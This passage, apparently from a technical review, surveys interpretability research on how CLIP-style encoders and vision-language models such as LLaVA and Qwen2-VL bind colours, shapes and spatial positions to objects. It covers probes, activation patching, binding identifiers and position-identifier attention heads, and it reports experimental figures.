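| What's Up, spatial relations in photographs | 31% | 31% |
| ImageNet, naming a single object | 56% | 46% |

On the simple shapes, the matrix did equally well without deliberately swapped captions. Every caption there consists of a few colours and shapes, so an ordinary batch already contains close competitors. This supports the idea that CLIP's original training lacked such competitors.

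On photographs, the gains on ARO depended on the swapped captions. Without them, accuracy on relations was 59%, slightly below unmodified CLIP's. Some of the improvement may come from the wording alone. Image embeddings tend to share a component, and the matrix can learn to give scrambled sentences a low score against it, whatever the picture shows.

The correction also fails on new combinations. On Lewis and colleagues' split, which keeps certain colour-shape pairs, such as brown and cube, out of training, the matrix scored 1.3% and a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. The 95% on simple shapes comes from a split in which each coloured shape appeared in training and only the combination of objects in the scene was new. The matrix can bring out bindings for colour-shape pairs seen in training, but it hasn't learned a rule that extends to new pairs.

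### Left and right

The unchanged score on What's Up shows that a correction for colours doesn't carry over to positions. Training the matrix on spatial captions instead raised accuracy on this test from 31% to 54%, so the image embeddings must contain some spatial information.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, looked for it in ten encoders of the CLIP and SigLIP families. They used the fact that mirroring a photograph exchanges left and right. If *z* is the embedding of a photograph and *z*′ that of its mirror image, the part that changes sign under mirroring is

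*z*⁻ = ½(*z* − *z*′)

For any list of weights *w*, the scores *w*·*z* and *w*·*z*′ differ by 2*w*·*z*⁻, so a linear score can distinguish a photograph from its mirror image only through *z*⁻. On the What's Up photographs, which show two objects against a simple background, a probe on *z*⁻ distinguished left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. Using CLIP's own score for a caption such as "a mug to the left of a plate" to choose between a photograph and its mirror image did no better than chance for all ten encoders.

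Rewording the captions hardly helped. The researchers searched a million captions for a pair that would separate left from right, but nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance, and the tenth reached a median of 68%. They attribute this to the geometry of the embeddings. Captions with "left" and "right" have almost the same embedding, with a cosine between 0.972 and 0.996. The small difference between them is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the images differ, so the dot product of the two is close to zero.

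However, a probe on these photographs may not need to know which object is where. Only one of the two objects moves within each set, so the probe could learn to detect whether anything stands on the far left or the far right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removed this cue in a second experiment. They pasted two cut-out objects on a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright. The objects therefore filled the same two places whether the cat was on the left and the dog on the right or the other way round. From the pooled embedding, the single vector for the whole image, probes could tell almost perfectly whether the objects lay side by side or one above the other. In nine of the ten encoders, even non-linear probes could not tell which object was on which side, so the score cannot use that information.

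The vectors of the individual patches still contained the answer. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou recovered it without training anything, and so did Li and colleagues. Their methods differ in detail, but both compare every patch with the word "mug" to find the mug's average position, do the same for the plate, and subtract one horizontal position from the other. On ARO's left-right captions, Li and colleagues' method scored 90.5% with CLIP's frozen patches, compared with 49.6% for CLIP's own score. With unrelated images, the method's result fell to 49.0%, so the wording of the captions did not help it.

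Li and colleagues call this gap readout blindness. A readout is any rule that turns a model's vectors into a score or an answer. They prove that some readouts must fail whatever the encoder has learned. One kind adds up how well each word matches the image and ignores word order. "Mug left of plate" and "plate left of mug" contain the same words, so they get the same total. Another kind compares relations between words with relations between image patches, but uses a symmetric measure such as distance. If the mug is at 0.3 of the image's width and the plate at 0.7, the distance is 0.4 whether it is measured from mug to plate or from plate to mug. The signed difference is +0.4 from mug to plate and −0.4 from plate to mug, so a readout that uses it can distinguish the two captions.

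These proofs don't cover CLIP's standard score, because its text encoder processes the whole caption in order and swapping the nouns changes the embedding. The score fails on left and right in experiments, but nobody has proved that it must. The patch vectors show which patches contain something like a mug, but the method takes the horizontal positions from the patch grid rather than from the vectors. Any other system that uses these vectors also needs a source for the positions.

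Training on captions that state spatial relations has not yet solved the problem. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 annotated images, with up to 100% of the captions stating a true spatial relation. Accuracy on left and right averaged 50.0%. In three further runs, each batch also contained the left-right counterpart of every example, a close competitor that ordinary batches lack. Accuracy remained between 47% and 53%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite an earlier study in which similar training raised accuracy from 49% to 56% or 57%. A lack of close competitors may explain CLIP's trouble with colours, but supplying them was not enough to teach left and right at this scale.

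LLaVA-1.5 passes CLIP's patch vectors to its language model, so it doesn't depend on the pooled embedding. In tests by Li and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version still answered only 65.7% of ARO's left-right questions correctly. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 89.7%, about the same as the simple subtraction of positions using CLIP's patches.

### Colour and shape in the patch vectors

The same contrast between pooled and patch vectors appears in the binding of colours to shapes. Earlier work had found that vision transformers represent which patches belong to the same object, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. But grouping two patches together does not settle whether the encoder also ties features such as red and square to one object. They therefore defined a measure of this in bits:

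*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

*O* is a list that states, for every possible object, whether the scene contains it. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about this list before we see the model's vectors *Z*, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose we know the features are red, blue, cube and sphere, and the two possible pairings are equally likely. The uncertainty is then one bit. If a probe uses the vectors to identify the pairing with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the vectors have supplied 0.53 bits.

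The researchers estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of trained probes. Their scenes had 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The encoder was DINOv2-Large, which learned from images without captions. From its summary vector, a linear probe recovered 14.3% of the binding information, a quadratic probe 44.9% and a deep network 48.5%. These figures are lower bounds, since a better probe could only raise them, but the deep network's small gain over the quadratic probe suggests that little more is available.

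The quadratic probe can multiply entries of the vector together. A simpler version, which used one set of weights per colour and one per shape and multiplied the two results, did almost as well. The quadratic probe therefore reads combinations as products, like the interaction term in the algebra above. The linear probe recovered less than 1% of the information that remains once the list of colours and shapes is known. That is far below the 96% that linear probes scored on CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes, but the two experiments used different encoders and very different numbers of objects.

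When a probe could select among all the patch vectors instead, it recovered 92.2% of the binding information. It nearly always gave the most weight to a patch on the object in question.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, ran a similar comparison on encoders trained with captions. Each image contained one small target, a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these shared the target's colour and others its shape, but none had both a target colour and a target shape. The probe had to name the target's colour and shape. To check that it used the target, the researchers swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which left the overall count of colours and shapes unchanged. A probe got credit only if it was right both before and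 after the swap, which happens by chance 2.8% of the time.

With SigLIP, a probe on the encoder's summary vector scored 3.2% and one on the average of all patches scored 3.5%, although both were perfect when the target appeared alone. A foveated probe scored 93.5% without being given the target's location. It learns a single query vector, compares it with every patch, and takes an average in which the best-matching patches count most. A probe given the location scored 99.3%. With CLIP, the summary-vector probe scored 8.7% and the foveated probe scored 99.2%.

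Averaging over patches explains much of the loss. SigLIP divides the image into 729 patches. If a target covers four of them and its colour changes, the average over all patches moves by only 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the average change in those four. Every other object also adds variation. Altering the surrounding objects changed the pooled vectors 7 to 15 times as much as altering the target did. For the foveated probe, the ratio was about 0.3.

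The patch vectors may not need an interaction term for this task. If a query added evidence for the target colour to evidence for the target shape, the target would score two points and every other object at most one. Because only one small object lies under each patch, listing the features there is enough to bind them. In feature integration theory, human attention plays a similar role.

The advantage is smaller on photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues used pairs of questions about two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as the colours of the upper and the lower animal. With SigLIP, the probes on pooled vectors answered both questions correctly for about 4% of pairs, compared with 2.3% for a probe given only the questions. The foveated probe, whose query now came from the question, reached 17%. Even with the object's location supplied, accuracy was only 33%. They attribute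 this largely to unreliable colour labels and objects with several colours, so the low figure is weak evidence about the encoder.

Huang and colleagues also compared CLIP with DINOv2. They joined each encoder's summary vector to the average of its patch vectors and measured how much of the binding information, beyond the list of features, a probe could recover.

| Images | DINOv2-Large | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels |
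|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured flat shapes | 41.8% | 47.7% | 56.4% |
| Rendered 3D objects | 61.0% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Photographs, colours | 41.8% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| Photographs, frequent attributes | 47.0% | 39.9% | 45.6% |

CLIP scores higher in three of the four rows, so training with captions doesn't seem to have left its pooled vectors with less binding information than those of an encoder trained on images alone. CLIP's higher scores at 336 pixels suggest that finer patches help. No equivalent comparison exists for the patch vectors, because Huang and colleagues measured them only in DINOv2, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested only encoders trained with captions.

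## Binding identifiers: from words in a text to objects in a picture

The patch vectors can keep an object's colour and shape together, but many questions also require the language model to connect that object with words. Suppose a picture shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the prompt puts item P in the green object and item I in the red one. To find which item the sphere contains, the model has to link the word "sphere" to certain patches, those patches to the phrase "green object", and that phrase to P. It could do this by giving the patches and words that belong together a common tag, or binding identifier. The idea comes from research on text-only language models.

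### Matching names to countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's text-only model LLaMA-30b short passages that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the two lives in. The names are the entities in this task, and the countries are their attributes. The hypothesis is that the model's internal vectors at these words are sums:

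*Z*(name) = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)

*Z*(country) = *g*(country) + *b*′(*k*)

The content vectors *f* and *g* represent the particular name and country. The number *k* is 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The identifiers *b*(*k*) and *b*′(*k*) are a matching pair of vectors that depend only on *k*, whatever the name and country are. If the question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose identifier matches Bob's and answers with its capital.

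As a simplified example, suppose each identifier is a single number, +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, and the model multiplies two identifiers to test whether they match. For a question about Bob, France scores (−1)(+1) = −1 and Thailand scores (−1)(−1) = +1, so the answer is Bangkok. If we swap the identifiers on the two countries, France has −1, so Bob matches France and the model should answer Paris. Swapping the identifiers on the names as well should bring the answer back to Bangkok.

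To make this swap in the real model, Feng and Steinhardt needed only the difference between the identifiers. They averaged the vectors at the second country over many passages and subtracted the average at the first country. Because any country can occur in either place, the content vectors roughly cancel out, leaving *b*′(1) − *b*′(0), which is −2 in the example. Adding it to France's identifier turns +1 into −1, and subtracting it from Thailand's turns −1 into +1. In LLaMA-30b, swapping the countries' identifiers reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, and so did swapping the names' identifiers. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

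The hypothesis also implies that the vectors at a country contain no information about the person who lives there except the identifier, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. It can be tested by taking a second passage that begins with Carol and Italy, and pasting the vectors at "Italy" over those at "France". When asked which city Alice lives in, the model should then answer Rome, because Italy was in the first pair of its own passage and so carries the identifier that matches Alice's. If the vectors recorded Carol's name instead, Alice would have no match. The model's answers matched the prediction based on identifiers.

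Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether binding depends on where the tokens appear in the passage. LLaMA applies its position code only when attention compares two tokens, so researchers can change a stored vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely changed the answers. Giving a country a later position slightly raised its probability, whichever person the question mentioned. They treat this as a general bias and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

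All these experiments kept the rest of the stored vectors fixed, so they test how the model uses identifiers when it answers, but not how it assigns them while processing the passage.

The identifiers seem to lie in a continuous subspace rather than form a fixed set of separate tags. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between two pairs' identifiers, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new identifiers made by mixing identifier differences in various proportions. Most mixtures worked as long as the two new identifiers were far enough apart, but accuracy stayed near 50% when they were close together. In the simplified example, identifiers of +1 and +0.9 would give both countries almost the same score, so the model could easily confuse them.

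The identifiers also carry over between tasks. With three names and three countries, the model scored 88% when the researchers replaced its identifiers with estimates from the same task. It scored 87% with identifiers from passages that listed all the names before any of the countries, and 71% with identifiers from sentences about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing.

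However, the model bound labels to options differently in one multiple-choice task. The prompt gave Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the options "Negative" and "Positive" with letter labels, followed by a film review to classify. Feng and Steinhardt copied vectors from a prompt with the same words in the same order but the letters swapped. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option word was nearly enough to swap the model's answers. The identifiers were the same in both prompts, so these vectors must have contained the letters themselves. They call this direct binding.

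### Order, and what happens in longer lists

Position independence means that the model doesn't depend on where the tokens lie when it answers, but the stored vectors could still record the order in which the pairs appeared. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found such a record in Llama2-7B. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with an unfinished sentence about one box. They collected the vectors at the box's letter in that last sentence and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they had appeared in the text.

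Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps still gave "map", and four gave "string", so the model skipped the coat in the fourth box. Dai and colleagues attribute this mismatch between steps and boxes to the continuous scale, on which each place in the order occupies a range of values. They call the record of order an ordering identifier and argue that it differs from token position. To separate the two, they wrote texts in which repeated statements moved a box to a later token without changing its place in the order.

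A number for each place in the order works well for a few pairs but badly for many. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 20 groups in nine text models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the models also retrieve answers in two other ways. The researchers separated the three with patching. Suppose the original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what this vector contains:

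- If it contains Ann's place in the list, the answer is jam, because Joe and jam come second in the original. This is positional retrieval.
- If it contains the name Ann, the answer is ale, which Ann loves in the original. This is lexical retrieval.
- If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer is pie. This is reflexive retrieval.

The pointer is useful when the answer comes before the word mentioned in the question. In "Tim loves tea", the vectors at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, so matching on "tea" would not find Tim directly. To check that the copied vector held a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched at the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

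In Gemma-2-2b, positional retrieval almost entirely determined the answer at the two ends of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle went to groups near the expected position. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise and picked out single groups. A formula that combined all three signals predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assigning equal probabilities. The 0.44 understates how much position can explain, because it assumes that the positional signal picks out exactly one group. A version that let the signal spread to neighbouring groups scored 0.69 to 0.84 without the other two signals.

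Vision-language models are usually built on a language model already trained on text, so they could inherit any of these methods. Training on images may also change how much a model relies on each one. In a controlled retrieval task in *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a transformer trained only on text correctly answered every question that resembled its training data, but only 37.2% of those that didn't. Further training on an image version of the task raised the second figure to 69.5%, even though the test was still in text. The paper attributes this gain to a shift from positional retrieval to symbolic binding, which relies less on an item's place in the list. Similar shifts appeared in four families of pretrained models. However, the method a model learned could vary with the vision encoder, and even between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

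### Pictured objects and their descriptions

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, tested whether identifiers also link images to text. They used the task with the sphere and the cube. Each image showed two rendered 3D objects with different shapes and colours. The text referred to the objects only by colour and assigned each an item named by a random capital letter, and the question referred to an object only by shape. The hypothesis extends the earlier sums from two terms to three:

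*Z*(object) = *f*(object) + *b*(*k*)

*Z*(colour word) = *g*(colour) + *b*′(*k*)

*Z*(item) = *h*(item) + *b*″(*k*)

If the model works this way, the patches over the green sphere, the word "green" and the letter P all have identifiers for *k* = 0, and the model answers a question about the sphere by retrieving the item with the matching identifier.

The model was LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which encodes several crops of each image. Each object appeared in two crops and covered a 5-by-5 block of tokens in each. The researchers got the best results when they also changed a margin of three tokens on every side, so the change covered an 11-by-11 block per crop, including a good deal of background.

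They first tested factorizability. In one example, they replaced the vectors over a green sphere with those over a yellow cone from another image. When asked what the cone contained, the model favoured the item that the text had assigned to the green object. Replacing the vectors at an item's letter had the corresponding effect. The model also favoured the right items when the researchers gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two objects, the two colour words or the two items.

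For the swaps, they estimated the differences between identifiers from a separate collection with other shapes, other colours and lower-case letters. Any effect on the test images would therefore have to come from something other than the particular shapes, colours and letters. The table gives the share of cases in which the originally correct item had the higher probability.

| Identifiers swapped on | Question about the first object | Question about the second object |
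|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Objects | 0% | 5% |
| Items | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% |
| Objects, items and colour words | 100% | 95% |

The results of the swaps on objects and items closely match those in LLaMA-30b, and random vectors of the same length changed nothing. This is good evidence that the model matches something in the object's patches with something at the item's letter. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with only 20 test cases, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

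The evidence about the colour words is much weaker. Saravanan and colleagues predicted that swapping the colour words' identifiers would have no effect, because the object and its item still match each other. But the result would be the same if the colour words had no identifiers. Testing whether they do would require a question whose answer depends on the identifier at the colour word.

It is also unclear what the identifiers on the objects represent. The two objects always occupied the same two places, so the average difference between their identifiers is also the average difference between those two locations. The position-independence test doesn't settle this, because it changed only the language model's position code and left intact any location information the vision encoder had put into the patch vectors. Because the text follows the image, the model has to derive the patches' identifiers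 from the image, and the text tokens then have to acquire matching ones.

A model could in principle make that match without using colour. Saravanan and colleagues numbered objects and descriptions together, so the first object in the image was apparently also the first in the text, and a model could answer correctly by pairing them in order. Presenting the descriptions in reverse order would test this. The study also used just one model and two objects, so it can't show whether identifiers become confused in the crowded scenes where vision-language models make most of their binding errors.

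Larger models can make links of this general kind. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave an image and a caption arbitrary names, such as Dax and Wug, and the model had to retrieve the content that went with one of the names. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B were almost perfect, and InternVL3-14B did less well but far better than chance. However, these results cover only the models' answers, which could come from either direct binding or identifiers.

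### Identifiers from symbols in the image

Some identifiers may come from marks that people add to a picture. Izadi and colleagues had already found that drawn lines improved search and counting. To find out why, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, divided images into four rows, put a different symbol (&, #, $ or @) beside each, and used the same symbols in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention became more concentrated within each row, both among image tokens and between the image and the model's description. The researchers propose that each symbol gives the objects in its row a shared identifier, which they call a grounding ID.

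For a causal test, they used images with one object per row and questions such as "What is in row @?" They took the vectors over two objects in one image and pasted them into another image, swapping the two rows. The vectors for a green square in row @ might end up in row &, but when asked about row @, the model still answered "green square". Accuracy fell from 100% to 2% when measured against the symbols now beside the objects, but was 98% when measured against the symbols beside them in the first image.

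The pasted vectors may also have kept a trace of the object's old location, which could lead to the same answers if the symbols were in the same rows in both images. A second experiment makes this less likely. The receiving image had entirely different symbols, such as + and %, but the question used a symbol from the first image. In 86% of cases, the model named the object that had been beside that symbol. Location alone would not explain this, because the receiving image did not contain that symbol, so nothing in it linked the question to a row.

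These identifiers are less abstract than those of Feng and Steinhardt. Hasani and colleagues calculated how the vectors over one symbol differ from those over another, and did the same for the objects beside the symbols. The two sets of differences were closely aligned, so an object's vectors seem to contain a trace of the particular symbol next to it. This is more like the direct binding of letters to options in the multiple-choice task than like binding through a content-free number.

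The symbols mainly reduced how often the model described objects that weren't there. In scenes of 20 objects, the share of described objects that were in the image rose from 18% to 67% when the symbols appeared in both the image and the prompt. It reached 40% with symbols only in the image and 32% with symbols only in the prompt. The share of objects in the image that the model described rose only from 47% to 50%. The swapping experiments used images of four objects, on which the model already made no mistakes. They show that the identifiers control the answer in simple scenes, but the improvement in crowded scenes could have other causes, such as a more orderly scan of the image.

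Ordinary pictures have no symbols beside their objects, so a model that relies on identifiers has to base them on something else. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models use identifiers based on an object's location in the image.

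## Place as an index: retrieving an object's features in Qwen2-VL

Assouel and colleagues call this kind of location-based tag a position identifier. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, covers only Qwen2-VL-7B. A longer version, from the 2026 ICLR conference, covers seven models and revises some details.

In the main task, the model is given an image of coloured shapes on a grid and has to complete a caption that names all of them except one. If the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the prompt might be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model should continue with "blue circle". Each shape covers a two-by-two block of image tokens, so the model also has to treat four tokens as one object.

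A model can answer correctly without binding features to objects. If an image contains red, blue, square and circle, and the caption has already mentioned red and square, the model could find blue and circle by elimination from an unordered list of features. Elimination wouldn't depend on where the objects were, so the researchers could rule it out by changing what the model records about their positions.

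### From a name to a place, and from the place to features

They propose that Qwen2-VL uses three groups of attention heads:

- Matching heads act at the words "red square". They find the image tokens that fit these words and copy the position identifier stored there, "left", to the words.
- Position-identifier heads act at the last token, "a". They collect the identifiers of the objects already named and produce the identifier of a remaining place, "right".
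- Feature-retrieval heads act at the same token in later layers. They use "right" as a query, find the image tokens whose keys match it, and bring back blue and circle.

(The 2026 version renames the matching heads "ID retrieval heads" and the position-identifier heads "ID selection heads".)

The matching heads use content to find an object's image tokens and copy its place from them. The feature-retrieval heads then use that place to find the object's tokens and copy their content. Because heads find tokens by their keys and copy their values, the identifiers should matter in the image tokens' values in the earlier layers and in their keys in the later ones.

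### Finding the steps in the layers

To see what the last token represents, the researchers used images of six shapes and varied which shape was missing from the caption and where it was in the image. They applied principal component analysis to the vectors at that token. Along the first two principal components, the vectors in layers 19 and 20 clustered by the place of the missing object, while different colours and shapes overlapped. In layers 23 to 27, the vectors clustered by colour and shape, and the places overlapped.

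Representational similarity analysis uses the whole vectors. As Haputhanthri and colleagues did with single letters, the researchers compared the similarities between vectors, here for every pair of trials, with two ideal patterns:

place similarity = 1 − *d*/*d*(max)

feature similarity = ½ (same colour + same shape)

Here *d* is the distance between the objects' places in the two trials, and each "same" term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For example, a missing red square and a missing red circle have a feature similarity of ½. At the last token, the model's similarities fitted the place pattern best in layers 18 to 21 and the feature pattern best in layers 23 to 26. At the comma after each object already named in the caption, that object's place was clearest in layers 14 to 17.

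Like a probe, both methods show only that information is present. To find the heads that use it, Assouel and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time from a run on a second image with the same caption. Their causal mediation score is

*s* = (*M*′(new) − *M*′(old)) − (*M*(new) − *M*(old))

*M* is the model's score for a word before the patch, and *M*′ is the score after it. "Old" is the original answer, and "new" is the answer the patch should produce if the head does what the researchers suppose. If "blue" scores 10 and "red" scores 6 in the normal run, and the patch changes these to 7.5 and 8.5, then *s* = 1 − (−4) = 5.

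The table shows the three patches for the image with the red square and the blue circle. The layers are from the 2026 version.

| Heads | Second image | Place of the patch | Predicted answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Same objects, places exchanged | "red square" | red | 12–16 |
| Position-identifier | Same objects, places exchanged | last token | red | 18–19 |
| Feature-retrieval | Green triangle replaces the blue circle | last token | green | 20–27 |

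When the objects swap places, the missing object is still the blue circle, but it is now on the left. A head that carries its features outputs the same thing as before, so patching that head changes nothing. A head that carries its place now outputs "left". The red square is on the left in the original image, so patching this head should make the model wrongly repeat "red". Elimination can't explain this error, because the two images contain the same features. In the last row, the place stays the same and the features change, which singles out the feature-retrieval heads.

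The first version used slightly different prompts and patches, and placed the matching heads in layers 15 to 17, the position-identifier heads in 18 to 21 and the feature-retrieval heads in 21 to 27. The order is the same, but the boundaries are evidently approximate. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best single head had an effect score of about 2 for feature retrieval, 0.5 for producing the place and 0.2 for matching, so matching probably depends on many heads that each contribute a little.

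Attention patterns support these separate roles. In images of four objects, the feature-retrieval heads attended from the last token to the patches of the object the model was about to name, and the matching heads mostly attended from an object's words to its patches. The position-identifier heads attended mainly to the words for the object named just before. This is odd if these heads compute which place is still missing, since that depends on all the objects in the caption.

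Part of the answer may be that the model follows a fixed order. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to list four objects in a two-by-two grid, it went along the top row and then the bottom row in every test image. With irregular arrangements, it only tended to follow reading order. One head in layer 17 attended from an object's words to the next object in reading order, even when the caption used another order. For a caption in reading order, the model could use a rule such as "go to the next place" without checking which object is missing.

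### Swapping the keys

If the feature-retrieval heads use place to find an object, swapping the place information in two objects' keys should make the heads attend to the wrong object. To test this, the researchers showed Qwen2-VL a two-by-two grid of objects, each with its own colour and shape, and had it complete a sentence about the colour of one shape.

Let *x*(A) be the average key of the four image tokens at place A in a given layer. The researchers first averaged the difference between two places over many images:

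*D* = average of [*x*(B) − *x*(A)]

Colours and shapes roughly cancel out, as the content did in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments on text. The researchers then added the difference to the keys *K* of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B:

*K*′(A) = *K*(A) + *D*

*K*′(B) = *K*(B) − *D*

As a simplified example, suppose the place part of a key is (−1, 1) for the upper left and (1, 1) for the upper right, and a query for the upper left is also (−1, 1). The query's dot product is 2 with the upper-left key and 0 with the upper-right key, so attention favours the object on the left. The difference *D* is (2, 0). After the swap, the object on the left has (1, 1) and the one on the right has (−1, 1), so with the same query, attention now favours the object on the right. The values haven't changed, so the head retrieves that object's real colour.

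When the researchers made this change in layers 21 to 28, Qwen2-VL gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the two places. The change had far less effect in the layers before 21, which is expected if the model searches by place only in later layers. It also had far less effect when made in all layers at once, which doesn't obviously follow from the proposal. This may be because changing the early keys disturbs the exchange of information among the image tokens.

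The researchers also swapped the place information in the values. In layers 5 to 15, this should cause the word for the shape to receive the wrong place information, and it significantly affected the model's answers.

### More models and less regular images

A regular grid doesn't show whether an object's identifier represents its location in the image or its location relative to the other objects. To separate the two, Assouel and colleagues put a two-by-two group of objects in each corner of a three-by-three grid in turn. The centre of the grid was always part of the group, but it was the group's lower-right position in one image and its upper-left in another. In the Qwen models, the vectors at the last token reflected an object's place in the group more than its place in the image. Patching the identifiers from one arrangement into another gave the same result. The tendency was weaker in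 the LLaVA models.

The 2026 version also tests rendered scenes of two coloured animals, such as a red dolphin and a white camel on a beach. The researchers subtracted the identifier for one side and added the identifier for the other, and the model named the colour of the animal on the side they had chosen. This worked in more than 79% of cases for each of the three groups of heads in all seven models. But they tried many intervention strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best setting for each, so the figure somewhat overstates how reliably the intervention works.

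Nobody knows in advance which identifier a model gives to each object in a photograph, so the researchers relied on the order in which the model listed the objects. They averaged the output of the position-identifier heads at the point where the model was about to name its first object. When they inserted this average as the model was about to name its second object in other photographs, the model often repeated the first object instead. Since the first object can be almost anywhere in a photograph, the average is unlikely to represent one location and may represent something closer to "first in the list", like the ordering identifiers that Dai and colleagues found in text.

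The identifiers also seem to work in other tasks. Five models correctly answered more questions about what is above, below, left or right of an object when the researchers took the identifier for the correct place from the caption task and added it. This shows that the models can use the identifier for such questions, but they may not normally produce it well enough.

The blog post *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* describes an outside attempt to repeat the 2026 experiments. The order of steps was the same in most models, and the preference for relative places also reappeared. But in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the different groups of heads were in overlapping layers. Several interventions also failed in the LLaVA models.

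The largest disagreement is over the key swap. The 2026 version reports that it was highly effective in six models, but the reproduction did not obtain similar results. The reproduction scored each head on one example per condition instead of 50, so it may have chosen the wrong layers, but using 36 examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve the results. The 2026 swap is also a less exact exchange than the original, because it adds and subtracts twice the difference between places. In the simplified example, the keys would become (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which no real object has. Doubling the difference shifts attention more strongly towards the wrong object, but it also makes the experiment weaker evidence of a simple exchange of identifiers. The researchers did improve the experiment by making the change before the model applied its position code to the keys, so the place information they moved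 must be in the image tokens' own vectors.

The reproduction also differs from the original study on counting. When Assouel and colleagues switched off the 250 heads with the highest mediation scores in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, about a tenth of the total, its accuracy in counting three to eight shapes fell to 0%. Accuracy was almost 70% when they instead switched off the 500 lowest-scoring heads. In the reproduction, accuracy was similar whether the heads came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Even the original result doesn't show that counting depends specifically on position identifiers, since the highest-scoring heads may be more important for many tasks.

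### Errors when objects share features

Campbell and colleagues found that models do worse when the objects in a scene have few distinct colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues looked for the cause in Qwen2-VL. On three-by-three grids, their feature-poor scenes contained all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, while each object in their feature-rich scenes had a unique colour and a unique shape. The model named the missing object correctly in 99% of the feature-rich scenes and 89% of the feature-poor ones. On four-by-four grids, accuracy fell to 79% and 59% respectively.

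The similarity analysis also found that place was encoded more weakly in the feature-poor scenes, both at the words for the named objects and at the last token. To test whether this caused the errors, the researchers took the last token's vector in layer 18 and averaged it over feature-rich trials in which the missing object was at a given place. They then put this average into feature-poor trials with the missing object at the same place. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% on the smaller grid and from 59% to 70% on the larger one, closing about half of the accuracy gap on each grid.

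The patch supplies the correct place, so the result shows that a clear place vector is enough to prevent many of the errors. It is less certain that the benefit came from the feature-rich scenes. An average over feature-poor trials might have helped too, because averaging removes noise that varies from trial to trial. Comparing the two averages would show whether the feature-rich scenes mattered.

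The first version left open why the place vectors get worse. The 2026 version attributes this to interference when the caption's words retrieve their places. To see how this could happen, suppose that an object's attention score rises by 1 if it has the right colour and by 1 if it has the right shape, and that its weight is proportional to *e* raised to that score. When the matching heads look for the red square in a feature-poor three-by-three scene, the red square has a weight of *e*² ≈ 7.4. Two other red objects and two other squares have a weight of about 2.7 each, and the remaining four objects have a weight of 1 each. The red square therefore receives 7.4/22.3, or 33%, of the attention. In a feature-rich scene, no other object is red or square, so the other eight have a weight of 1 each and the red square receives 7.4/15.4, or 48%. The identifier that the heads copy to the words "red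 square" is a weighted average over all these places, so it is less distinct in the feature-poor scene.

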